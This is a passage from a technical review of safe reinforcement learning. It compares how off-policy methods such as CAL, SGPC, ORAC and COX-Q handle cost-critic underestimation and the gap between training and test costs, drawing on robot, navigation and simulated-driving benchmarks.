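One remedy is to leave a margin below the cost limit. WCSAC (Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic), which Qisong Yang and colleagues published in 2021, extends SAC-Lagrangian by estimating how much cost varies between episodes. It then applies the limit to the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth.

If episode costs follow a normal distribution, the worst tenth of episodes average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. For a policy with a mean cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, that average is about 3.75, which exceeds a limit of 2.5. To meet the limit with the same standard deviation, the policy would have to lower its mean to about 0.75.

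This margin can offset an underestimate, but its size depends on how variable the episodes are rather than on the critic's error. So it does not shrink as the critic improves, and it gives a policy with steady costs little protection from a critic that consistently underestimates them. Wu and colleagues also found that learning the variance, as WCSAC does, was less stable than measuring the disagreement among several critics, and suggested that this partly explains WCSAC's weaker results in their tests.

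### CAL: a margin that depends on uncertainty

Wu and colleagues built their own algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), on SAC. It trains several cost critics, four for simulated running robots and six for Safety Gym. The critics have the same design and the same data but start from different random weights. Where data are plentiful their predictions should converge, and where data are scarce they tend to differ. CAL replaces the single prediction with an upper confidence bound,

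Q_c^UCB = mean of the predictions + k × standard deviation of the predictions,

where k sets the degree of caution.

Suppose four critics predict 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.9 for an action with a true cost of 2.6. Their mean is 2.4, which is below the limit of 2.5. Their standard deviation is about 0.38, so with k = 0.5 the bound is 2.59 and the multiplier rises, as it should. The bound also makes the policy favour actions whose cost the critics agree on.

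The drawback is that the bound excludes some policies that are within the limit. If a policy's true cost is 2.4 but its bound is 2.6, CAL pushes it towards still lower cost and may give up reward for no reason. The second part of the algorithm is meant to reduce this loss over time. It replaces λ in the policy update with

effective multiplier = λ + κ × (Q_c^UCB − d), or 0 if that comes out negative,

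where κ is a positive constant and the bound is averaged over a batch. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 10, a bound of 2.59 gives an effective multiplier of 1.4. If the bound drops to 2.47, the multiplier drops to 0.2, and at 2.40 it is 0. The penalty therefore responds at once when the predicted cost crosses the limit in either direction, while λ itself moves slowly.

This comes from the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the squared violation to the training objective. Since λ already accumulates past violations, the effective multiplier has the same form as the one Stooke and colleagues obtained by adding a proportional term. The main difference is that CAL computes the multiplier from a deliberately high prediction of cost, whereas their on-policy version used the cost measured in fresh episodes.

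Wu and colleagues proved that if κ is large enough, the combined rate of change of the policy and the multiplier decreases steadily near a locally optimal policy. The policy should then stay in one region, so the robot collects more data there, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the bound falls towards the true cost. The policy can then move closer to the real limit. The proof assumes continuous time and treats the cost estimate as a fixed function of the policy, although the critics keep changing during training. It also provides no limit on how much cost the robot incurs before the updates settle.

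The experiments fit this account. On Hopper and on PointButton2, the hardest version of the Button task for the Point robot, the critics' disagreement fell towards zero and the bound approached the measured cost.

### What each part contributes

Removing the margin by setting k to 0 led to many more violations. On PointButton2 and CarButton1, the algorithm never learned a policy within the limit, so the augmented multiplier could not compensate for biased predictions. A larger k generally lowered cost in both training and tests, but too large a value limited reward.

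With κ at 0, reward and cost swung so widely that the algorithm did badly on both. Raising κ reduced the swings but made reward grow more slowly. The margin alone did not stabilize training either, and even with a much larger k than CAL's, it led to more violations and wider swings than the two parts together.

Wu and colleagues consider CAL's small number of tunable settings an advantage. They kept k at 0.5 on every task except one, but κ ranged from 10 on most tasks to 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, so a user with a new task may have to search a wide range of κ values. The number of critics mattered less. Adding critics generally lowered cost, but the benefit was clear only on the harder CarButton2 task.

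CAL also reuses its data heavily, making 20 updates per sample on most tasks. The baselines made fewer, so CAL may have outperformed them because it trained more on each sample. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the off-policy baselines 1, 10 and 20 updates per sample on Hopper and PointButton2. More updates raised the baselines' reward but did not improve their compliance with the limit.

In SAC-Lagrangian and related methods, reusing data for extra updates helps the policy find reward with fewer samples, but it does not correct cost predictions that are too low. The extra updates also take time. If each took 2 milliseconds, 20 million updates for 1 million samples would take 11 hours, and CAL trains four or six cost critics in each update.

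### CAL on the benchmarks

The main comparison covered Safety Gym's Button and Push tasks, simplified as in the CVPO experiments, and simulated robots that run under a speed limit. For each robot, the limit was half the speed that unconstrained PPO reached after a million samples. The off-policy baselines were WCSAC, CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian with PID terms, and each method had six training runs per task.

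Wu and colleagues measured test cost in separate evaluation episodes and training cost in the episodes that supplied the data. CAL outperformed the off-policy baselines on every task when samples were few. In the two tasks they examined most closely, its training cost became steadier and moved closer to the limit as training went on. They plotted the distribution of training cost for each quarter of the run but reported no total, so we can't tell exactly how many violations CAL avoids.

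Five on-policy methods each trained for 5 million samples. CAL earned about as much reward as the best of them on most tasks, with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. Interior-point Policy Optimization, one of the five, earned more than CAL on several Safety Gym tasks but did clearly worse on the running robots. None of the five met the limit on every task, so on-policy learning did not reliably produce a safe final policy on these tasks. Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, and Li and colleagues later used it as a baseline for simulated driving.

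### When unsafe events are rare

Early in training on PointButton2, CAL's upper bound did not exceed the true cost. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the sparse cost signal, which makes the predictions harder to learn.

The method depends on disagreement among the critics, but their predictions can be close together and still wrong. Suppose the true discounted cost is 5, but the buffer contains few unsafe steps and their cost has not yet spread back to earlier states. Four critics might then predict 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. Their standard deviation is about 0.014, so with k = 0.5 the bound is 0.107. To reach 2.5, k would have to be about 170. The multiplier stays near 0, and the robot drives through hazards until the buffer holds enough unsafe steps to correct the critics.

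Li and colleagues found the same early underestimation on Safety Gym navigation tasks with a limit of 10, along with violations in both training and tests. They concluded that this bias, rather than the way the robot explores, is the main bottleneck on tasks with sparse costs. As a possible remedy, they suggested prioritised replay, which draws some records from the buffer more often than others, so that rare unsafe steps could have more influence.

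In their comparison, the cost predictions of earlier off-policy methods, including CAL, were either overcautious or unstable. However, they ran CAL with one update per sample instead of 20, because they expected 20 to make it too conservative on sparse tasks. The result therefore applies to a modified CAL, and the two groups disagree about how much sample reuse suits these tasks.

### Off-policy Lagrangian methods in OmniSafe

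Li and colleagues cite the benchmark of OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, as evidence that off-policy methods struggle to meet cost limits both while collecting data and after deployment. Liu and colleagues ran several of the library's algorithms with its default settings on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained each method five times, using 1 million samples on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and 3 million on the rest. They tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. The table gives the average cost per test episode, and the cost limit is 25.

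| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | SAC with PID | TD3 with PID | CPO (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22.1 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 13.8 | 35.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 195.3 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 19.6 | 30.4 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 72.9 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 61.1 |
| Walker2d | 27.1 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 15.0 | 44.9 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 28.6 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 1.7 |
| PointGoal | 21.3 | 24.1 | 26.5 | 23.1 | 19.4 |
| CarGoal | 25.9 | 27.3 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 29.6 |
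| PointButton | 26.9 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 31.1 |

The off-policy methods exceeded the limit in 12 of 32 cases, and in eight of those by fewer than four unsafe steps. On average, they did better than their reputation suggests. Of the on-policy methods, CPO exceeded the limit on six of the eight tasks and CUP on two. Both also earned much less reward on the navigation tasks. On PointGoal, CPO earned 7.1 and CUP 9.9, compared with 20.6 for SAC-Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods may need more samples to stabilise, so this comparison favours off-policy learning. Still, with only 1 to 3 million samples, on-policy learning was not the safer choice.

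The averages hide large differences between training runs, which matter because a user deploys a single policy. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost on HalfCheetah is 195.3, with a standard deviation of 389.3. One policy with a cost of about 976 and four with none would give nearly the same figures. On Hopper, its mean of 17.1 and standard deviation of 34.1 would also fit one policy with a cost of about 85 and four with none. Other combinations could produce similar figures, but if this is what happened, SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on Hopper on average while one of its five policies had more than three times the permitted cost.

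A stricter limit did not reliably make the policies safer. On Hopper, TD3-Lagrangian's average cost was 72.9 with a limit of 25, fell to 7.3 with a limit of 15, and rose to 390 with a limit of 5.

### The same bias in on-policy methods

Costs can be underestimated even without old data. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared predicted with measured costs for two on-policy methods, CPO and PID-Lagrangian. Each measurement used 1,000 test episodes, ten times as many as Wu and colleagues used. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training in several environments.

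This weakens the usual contrast between the two families, but the error has different consequences in each. PID-Lagrangian sets its multiplier from the cost of fresh episodes, and CPO starts from the same kind of measurement when it checks a step. Both use the critic mainly to judge whether an action is more or less dangerous than average. If the critic's predictions are all 1 too low, that comparison hardly changes, because it depends on the difference between two predictions. The comparison becomes wrong when the underestimate is larger near hazards than elsewhere, since a dangerous action then looks ordinary. Both kinds of underestimate affect SAC-Lagrangian, because it uses the critic to choose actions and to set the multiplier.

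Gao and colleagues explained the bias with the same argument about choosing the lowest noisy prediction. This argument fits critics that score individual actions, as in SAC. It applies less directly to CPO and PID-Lagrangian, where the critic scores states and learns from recorded costs, but the measurements are still valid.

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) counters this underestimation by storing the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. This memory gives an on-policy method some of what a replay buffer provides. MICE compares each new state with the ten most similar states in memory and adds a cost that grows with the similarity. The added cost raises the critic's predictions near known hazards and leaves them almost unchanged elsewhere. Its weight increases when predictions fall below the costs in recent episodes and decreases when they rise above them.

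In six runs of 10 million samples per task, MICE generally had fewer violations than PID-Lagrangian and CUP, at a similar or higher reward. On the running robots, it kept to the limit as well as two methods designed for zero violations and earned more reward. Its cost predictions were also much closer to the measured costs. To test whether the extra cost reduced violations only by tightening the limit, Gao and colleagues replaced it with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. Placing the extra cost near known hazards therefore matters more than its size.

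Gao and colleagues also tried TD3's approach in reverse, training two cost critics and using the higher of their predictions. In the example with two actions, this would raise the average from 2.4 to 2.65 if all the errors were independent, nearly removing the bias, but would leave it at 2.4 if both critics made the same errors. In the experiments, the second critic reduced the underestimate without eliminating it, and they attributed the remainder to correlation between the two networks. Correlated errors also limit CAL's ensemble.

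MICE also has a worst-case bound on violation, which is CPO's bound minus the expected extra cost. CPO's bound is too loose to be useful in practice, so the case for MICE depends on its experiments. Li and colleagues note that the idea could in principle work in off-policy methods too.

### SGPC: checking the critic against fresh episodes

Liu and colleagues took another approach to stabilising off-policy methods, called SGPC (Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint). For each state in a training batch, the algorithm predicts the cost of the action the current policy would take. If that cost is over the limit, it samples 15 or 63 small random changes to the action and searches for one that reduces the predicted violation without altering the action much. The policy update then pulls the policy towards the safer action. The pull has its own multiplier, which can grow but never shrinks, so it returns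 at full strength if the policy drifts back over the limit. These corrections are made only during training updates, and the robot always carries out the policy's original action.

The algorithm corrects the critic by comparing its average prediction over a batch with the average discounted cost of the latest episodes. If the critic predicts 2.0 and the measured average is 2.7, the algorithm adds 0.7 to every prediction before judging which actions are safe. This gives an off-policy method some of the direct cost measurement that on-policy methods use, without requiring extra samples. Liu and colleagues call the correction a heuristic because a random batch contains states from all parts of an episode, whereas the discounted cost is measured from the beginning.

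The correction affects only the search for safer actions. The ordinary multiplier λ still depends on the uncorrected critic, which now scores the suggested action instead of the riskier one the policy would take. SGPC therefore relies more on the pull than on a correct λ to keep the policy safe. Liu and colleagues tested versions without the pull, but none without the correction, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from reducing the bias.

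The table gives reward, with cost per episode in brackets, for six of the eight tasks. The limit is 25.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC-SGPC | TD3-Lagrangian | TD3-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 (22.1) | 2,886 (7.0) | 2,540 (20.0) | 2,201 (5.0) |
| Hopper | 932 (17.1) | 1,121 (4.0) | 1,096 (72.9) | 827 (0.7) |
| Walker2d | 921 (27.1) | 2,831 (1.5) | 2,680 (14.1) | 2,851 (11.7) |
| PointGoal | 20.6 (21.3) | 25.6 (12.6) | 23.5 (24.1) | 23.3 (9.6) |
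| CarGoal | 34.8 (25.9) | 31.8 (13.0) | 29.9 (27.3) | 29.5 (14.4) |
| PointButton | 32.6 (26.9) | 29.4 (14.4) | 34.7 (16.5) | 33.8 (8.8) |

Both versions of SGPC had an average cost within the limit on all eight tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that SGPC does not need an exhaustive search for safer actions, but the number of candidates can greatly affect the cost. On Hopper, SAC-SGPC's cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, counting the unchanged action, and 41.9 with 64, which is over the limit. The default for the navigation tasks is 64.

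### What caution costs in reward

A more cautious method can also earn more reward. SAC-SGPC earned more than twice as much reward as SAC-Lagrangian on Ant and three times as much on Walker2d, at a much lower cost. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the policy no longer crossing the cost limit back and forth, which gives it more time to learn how to earn reward within the limit.

On the navigation tasks, SGPC reduced reward modestly. SAC-SGPC earned about 9 per cent less reward than SAC-Lagrangian on CarGoal and 10 per cent less on PointButton, with roughly half the cost. TD3-SGPC lost between 1 and 3 per cent on the three navigation tasks. Part of this loss is unnecessary, because a policy with 13 unsafe steps per episode and a limit of 25 could take more risk and perhaps earn more. But a designer who doubts the critic may accept the lower reward in exchange for a margin below the limit.

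Tighter limits reduce reward more for some methods than for others. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit on PointGoal from 25 to 5, TD3-SGPC's reward fell by only 5 per cent, from 23.3 to 22.1. SAC-SGPC's fell from 25.6 to 18.7, and its standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 9.7. SAC-SGPC's mean and standard deviation at the lower limit would fit four policies that earn about 23.5 and one that earns almost nothing. SAC-Lagrangian had a similar mean and spread on this task at all three limits, so the failure is probably not specific to SGPC.

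## Different policies for training and testing: COX-Q

The costs reported for SGPC are test costs, measured on finished policies, and do not include the unsafe steps the robots took while collecting data. Training and test costs can differ widely in off-policy learning because the behaviour policy need not match the target policy.

Even a plain method such as SAC trains with one policy and tests with another. For each state, its network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution over actions. During training, the robot draws its action from this distribution, which fills the buffer with varied actions. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) note in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* that the deployed policy typically uses only the mean action.

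Suppose a trained robot steers midway between two hazards, each 15 centimetres from its path. If the noise pushes it sideways by a random distance with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, it enters a hazard on about 13 per cent of its passes. Without the noise it never enters one, so the same network has a positive training cost and a test cost of zero.

Noise can also make training look safer than deployment. Suppose the robot reaches a fork where the right-hand route has a cost of 15 and the left-hand route has none. Its mean action steers slightly to the right, but the noise sends it left 40 per cent of the time. Its average training cost is 0.6 × 15 = 9, within a limit of 10. In deployment, with the noise off, it turns right every time, and its cost of 15 exceeds the limit.

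### On-policy methods in training and in tests

Li and colleagues state that training and test costs are identical for their on-policy baselines. That is true if the policy is tested at the same point in training and still chooses actions at random. But on-policy methods also explore by choosing actions at random, so the fork example applies to them too.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, found a large gap of this kind. They trained policies to run the engine of a simulated hybrid truck, whose battery had to finish each trip between 54.8 and 55.2 per cent charged. Each policy had to handle many ways of prioritising fuel use, emissions and wear. One of their methods was a version of PPO-Lagrangian, which is on-policy. On a highway trip, more than 99.7 per cent of its training runs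 ended within that range.

Rownak and colleagues then switched off the noise and tested ten trained policies, each with 32 sets of priorities. For two policies, 26 and 30 of the 32 trips ended below the band, by 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points. For the other eight, an average of about 30 trips ended within it. Some of the test priorities were more extreme than those usually sampled in training, but at least 11 of the 32 sets were not. With the worse of the two policies, at least 9 of those 11 trips still ended below the band.

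They also proved a bound on the gap. The violation without noise is at most the average violation with noise plus

½ × C × (total variance of the noise over the trip),

where C measures how sharply the effect of an action curves. As an illustration, suppose each step charges the battery by the square of the action. An action with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 then adds 0.01 on average, or 10 units over 1,000 steps. A policy that trains with this noise learns to rely on the extra 10 units and falls 10 units short when the noise is gone. If the effects were linear, C would be zero and the noise would make no difference on average.

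The truck's constraint applies to the final state of a battery, and a narrow band is easy to miss. The result therefore shows that the gap can be large in on-policy learning, but not how large it usually is under a limit on total cost. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, cover that case in theory. When a designer switches off the noise, the expected cost changes by at most

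L × σ × √(number of action dimensions),

where σ is the size of the noise and L measures how sensitive the total cost is to changes in the actions. Halving the noise halves the bound. L can grow with the length of the episode, and the bound does not tell the designer whether the cost will rise or fall.

Another gap depends on when cost is measured. A run's average cost includes the dangerous early part of training, and even a late average can be misleading if the multiplier oscillates. In the experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard multiplier method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint, while two modified methods satisfied it at the end.

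Even the latest on-policy batch is therefore a fair guide to test cost only if the deployed policy keeps the noise it used in training. In off-policy learning, researchers can deliberately make the training and test policies differ more.

### Optimistic exploration

Ordinary noise is an inefficient way to explore. Ciosek and colleagues pointed out that SAC and TD3 are equally likely to try actions on either side of the policy's mean. The policy reached that mean through many small updates, so it has often tried the actions on one side recently. Both methods also train on the lower of two reward predictions. If that prediction has a false peak, the policy settles on it and stops sampling the actions that would show that the prediction is wrong.

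Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic, keeps the cautious prediction for learning but explores with an optimistic one:

optimistic reward = mean of the critics' predictions + β × their standard deviation.

Before each action, the algorithm shifts the mean action in the direction that would raise this figure fastest. A cap δ on the KL divergence from the target policy limits the shift. With a single action dimension, the shift is √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the policy's noise, so a cap of 0.5 allows a shift of one standard deviation. The robot therefore tries actions that might be good and for which the critics' estimates differ, and training on the new records brings those estimates closer together.

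Ciosek and colleagues expected the cap to make catastrophically bad actions less likely. But their method had no cost signal, so nothing stopped the shift from leading the agent into a hazard with high reward behind it.

### ORAC

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) added cost to this scheme in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), builds on WCSAC. They argued that WCSAC's caution about the worst episodes can stop an agent from exploring enough to find a route that is both safe and rewarding.

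They demonstrated the problem in a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there. The long path always has a cost of 4. If a guard appears in 15 per cent of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which is within the limit of 5, but the worst 5 per cent of episodes have a cost of 20. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long path. WCSAC found the long path in 6 of 10 training runs and ORAC in all 10. When a guard appeared in 10 per cent of episodes, WCSAC found it in 3 runs and ORAC in 8.

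McCarthy and colleagues also reported that ORAC needed fewer steps than WCSAC at the higher guard probability, averaging 230,000 against 308,000. But they counted every failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000 steps, so it was faster when it did find the path, and ORAC's advantage in this setting came from getting stuck less often.

ORAC explores by shifting the action towards high optimistic reward and low optimistic cost, where the optimistic cost is the critics' mean prediction minus a multiple of their standard deviation. It also adjusts the weight on cost:

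exploration weight = λ + optimistic cost − limit, or 0 if that comes out negative.

Suppose the critics' mean prediction is 3.0, their standard deviation is 1.0 and the limit is 2.5. With a multiple of 1, the optimistic cost is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. If λ is 0.4, the weight is 0.4 + 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.1, which becomes 0. The robot then explores for reward alone, even though the mean prediction is over the limit. CAL would add to the prediction in this situation, whereas ORAC subtracts from it.

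Under ORAC's published formula and settings, the shift starts at four standard deviations of the policy's own noise and shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training. Early in training, the behaviour policy therefore takes actions that the target policy would almost never choose. ORAC still uses WCSAC's learning updates, so the finished policy can be cautious even after incautious exploration.

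On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, ORAC's advantage over WCSAC was small. When both applied the limit to the worst half of episodes, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 on PointGoal and WCSAC earned 33.8, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.5 over ten runs. On PointButton, ORAC earned slightly less than WCSAC (13.9 against 14.2), but the worst half of its episodes had an average cost of 9.6, which was within the limit, while WCSAC's average of 11.9 exceeded it.

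All these costs come from test episodes. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration, and they suggest a future method that switches between optimism and caution depending on whether the agent is within its limit.

### Direction and distance in COX-Q

Li and colleagues built such a method, Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q). Like ORAC, it shifts the mean action before each step, but it restricts both the direction and length of the shift.

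If the predicted cost is within the limit, the shift follows the reward gradient, the direction in which optimistic reward rises fastest. If the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q starts from the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient. This direction can still raise the cost when the reward gradient is much larger, or lower the reward when the cost gradient is much larger. If it would do either, COX-Q replaces it with the nearest direction that does neither.

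The following invented example has two action dimensions, steering to the right and accelerating, with equal noise in both.

| | Steer right | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient | 0 | 4 |
| Cost gradient | −1 | 2 |
| Reward gradient − 0.5 × cost gradient | 0.5 | 3 |
| Corrected direction | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Accelerating raises both reward and cost, while steering right lowers the cost. The uncorrected direction in the third row would raise the cost at a rate of 0.5 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 5.5. COX-Q removes the part that points along the cost gradient. The corrected direction changes the cost by 1.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 0 and still raises the reward. The robot now mostly steers right and accelerates only a little.

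In a case like this, the correction only keeps the cost constant, although Li and colleagues describe the aim as improving both reward and cost. The correction also relies on the optimistic cost prediction and on gradients that are accurate only for small shifts.

The length of the shift depends on how much of the cost budget remains:

step length = (limit − predicted cost) / (rate at which cost rises along the direction),

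up to a maximum. For this calculation COX-Q uses the critics' mean prediction. If the limit is 2.5, the predicted cost is 2.1 and the cost rises by 0.2 per unit of step, the longest permitted step is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If the predicted cost is already over the limit and would rise further, the step is zero and only the ordinary noise remains. If the cost would fall, COX-Q takes the longest step.

COX-Q adjusts the maximum using the average cost of its most recent records. Li and colleagues intend the maximum to shrink when this average exceeds the limit, although their printed formula has the opposite sign, which appears to be a misprint. The average gives the method a direct check on its current behaviour, similar to the one on-policy methods get from a fresh batch.

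The step length still depends on the critics. If the cost limit is 2.5 and the critics predict a cost of 2.0 when the true cost is 3.0, COX-Q calculates that the robot is 0.5 under the limit when it is already 0.5 over. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not control cost effectively while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

### Truncated quantile critics

To improve the predictions, Li and colleagues adopted truncated quantile critics (TQC), which *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles, values that describe the whole range of possible totals, instead of a single average. TQC pools the quantiles of all the critics and discards some of the highest to counter the tendency to overestimate reward. COX-Q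 discards some of the lowest quantiles for cost, which critics tend to underestimate.

Suppose one cost critic predicts the quantiles 0, 1, 2 and 5, and another predicts 0, 2, 3 and 7. The average of all eight is 2.5. Without the two zeros, it is about 3.3, so the multiplier responds to a higher cost.

The designer must choose how many quantiles to discard, and *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the best number differs between environments. Li and colleagues set the number for cost to 5 in velocity tasks and 0 in navigation and driving. They found that discarding too many in navigation could suppress learning, and they used WCSAC's average over the worst outcomes there instead.

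Pooling may also make the critics' predictions too similar in situations that the robot has rarely met, because every critic learns from the same mixture. Their disagreement, which guides the exploration, would then understate the uncertainty in those situations. Li and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

### Speed limits and hazards

Li and colleagues trained each method ten times on four simulated running robots, with a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. COX-Q's test cost soon fell almost to zero, while its training cost stayed flat near the cost limit. This is probably because a robot whose mean action keeps it just under the speed limit often exceeds it when noise and exploration push it faster. Every baseline had a higher training cost than COX-Q on at least one robot.

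The paper gives the cost limit as 5 unsafe steps per episode in one place and 25 in another, so it is unclear how strict the requirement was. On the humanoid, none of the baselines learned to move fast enough to reach the speed limit, so their low costs don't show good control.

The experiments also included five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, again with ten runs per method. COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, and clearly more on the two CarButton tasks and PointPush. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit. The on-policy methods kept to the limit but earned far less reward.

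To separate the effects, Li and colleagues compared the full algorithm with two reduced versions. Both kept the quantile critics, but one had no deliberate exploration and the other used ORAC's. All three algorithms earned more reward than the baselines, so most of the gain in reward came from the critics. On the running robots, both kinds of exploration raised cost during training, but COX-Q's rules kept the increase within the limit.

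On the navigation tasks, the three versions performed almost identically. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2 per cent on PointPush, so COX-Q's correction was seldom needed. This fits Li and colleagues' view that biased cost predictions were the main bottleneck, but the comparison shows only that changing the exploration made little difference. They inferred the role of the bias from the timing of the early violations and did not test a version without it.

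### Driving in simulated traffic

Li and colleagues ran a harder test in SMARTS, a driving simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent. The car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left across traffic at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights. It earned reward for covering distance and reaching its destination. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side had a cost of 10 and ended the trip. Li and colleagues had tried lower costs for lesser offences, but the car learned to drive off the road to avoid the higher cost of a collision.

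Li and colleagues trained each method once per scenario for 512,000 steps, or about 36 hours of driving at one decision every quarter of a second. They then tested each policy on 2,000 trips. The table gives the number of collisions and departures from the road during training, leaving out the first 5,120 steps, and the number of test trips that ended in a collision.

| Method | Overtaking: training | Overtaking: test | Intersection: training | Intersection: test | T-junction: training | T-junction: test |
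|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID-Lagrangian (on-policy) | 3,697 | 331 | 4,969 | 183 | 5,513 | 195 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,570 | 194 | 1,755 | 33 | 1,965 | 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 739 | 23 | 1,675 | 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 3,589 | 18 | 3,837 | 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 1,123 | 12 | 1,794 | 21 |

The on-policy method had the most unsafe events in training and the most test collisions in every scenario. Its results also show why the rate of unsafe events over a whole training run differs from the rate in testing, even for an on-policy method. At the intersection, 205 of its 2,000 test trips ended in a collision or off the road. If training trips had ended that way equally often, the 4,969 such events in training would have required about 48,000 trips of less than three seconds each.

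The off-policy methods rank differently on safety during training than in tests. CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios but more test collisions than ORAC and COX-Q. ORAC had the most unsafe training events of the four and the fewest or second-fewest test collisions.

In overtaking, however, ORAC's low collision count is misleading, because the car failed to reach its destination within a minute on 887 of its 2,000 test trips. Only 1,013 trips succeeded, compared with 1,806 for CAL and 1,897 for COX-Q. For every 100 successful trips, ORAC had 9.6 collisions, CAL 10.3 and COX-Q 5.2. By this measure, ORAC's policy was hardly safer than CAL's, and its training had more than twice as many unsafe events.

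The trade-off is clearer between CAL and COX-Q at the intersection, because almost all of their trips that avoided an accident also reached the destination. COX-Q had 1,123 unsafe events in training, 384 more than CAL's 739. In tests it had 12 collisions against CAL's 23, or 14 accidents against 24 if departures from the road are included. That is 5 fewer accidents per 1,000 trips, so the finished policy would have to make about 77,000 trips to offset the extra unsafe events in training. A designer who trains in simulation and deploys widely would choose COX-Q, while one who trains on public roads might prefer CAL.

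The comparison between ORAC and COX-Q gives the best evidence about exploration, because Li and colleagues rebuilt ORAC with the same quantile critics as COX-Q. COX-Q had 48 to 69 per cent fewer unsafe events during training than the rebuilt ORAC. Li and colleagues say almost no COX-Q trips ran out of time because the method corrects conflicting gradients, which also keeps caution from suppressing reward.

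But they did not run the quantile critics without deliberate exploration in the driving tasks. COX-Q sets its step to zero whenever the predicted cost is over the limit and would rise, so part of its advantage over ORAC may come from exploring less. The experiment also tests only part of COX-Q, because they switched off the adaptive maximum, which would have shrunk towards zero, and discarded no cost quantiles.

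It also doesn't test whether a method can keep the cost within a limit. Li and colleagues set the limit to 0.01, which at a cost of 10 per accident allows one accident in 1,000 trips. They wanted the car to stay over the limit during training so that reward and cost would conflict often. Even the best result, COX-Q's at the intersection, was seven accidents per 1,000 trips. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains why such extreme limits seldom cause oscillation. The cost never falls below the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising and training does not swing back towards reward. This makes the last policy less likely to come from a bad point in an oscillation, but such a limit doesn't test the difficulty that Lagrangian methods usually have near a limit.

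### One seed and an equal number of steps

Li and colleagues trained each driving policy with a single random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the random events in training. They gave the long training time as the reason. The 2,000 test trips measure each trained network's performance fairly well, but not how much performance would vary between training runs of the same method. This variation can be large, as it was for SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah.

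Some of the differences are uncertain even for these particular networks. The difference between 12 and 23 collisions has a standard error of about 6 from chance alone, so it is less than two standard errors. In overtaking, ORAC's 97 collisions and COX-Q's 99 are effectively equal. CAL's 186 are clearly more than either, although a second training run could change that order as well. ORAC had about two to three times as many unsafe training events as COX-Q in each of the three scenarios. This consistency provides some reassurance, but the scenarios are different tasks and cannot replace repeated runs of the same one.

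Training each method for the same number of steps, equal to 36 hours of driving, is the right way to compare sample efficiency, but it doesn't show how safe each policy would eventually become. The on-policy tests on Safety Gym used about 20 times as many steps, so the on-policy driver was probably far from fully trained. More training might have reduced its test collisions, but it could only have added to its total of unsafe events, which was already the highest.

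Methods trained for the same number of steps can also make different numbers of trips, because an accident ends a trip and the car starts another. In 512,000 steps, a car that crashes after 40 steps makes 12,800 trips, while one that uses the full minute makes about 2,100. A reckless policy therefore gets more chances to crash than one that waits behind the slow vehicle. Counting unsafe events per trip would separate the effect of dangerous driving from that of frequent restarts, but Li and colleagues do not report how many training trips each method made.

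## Training outside a simulator: robots and advertising auctions

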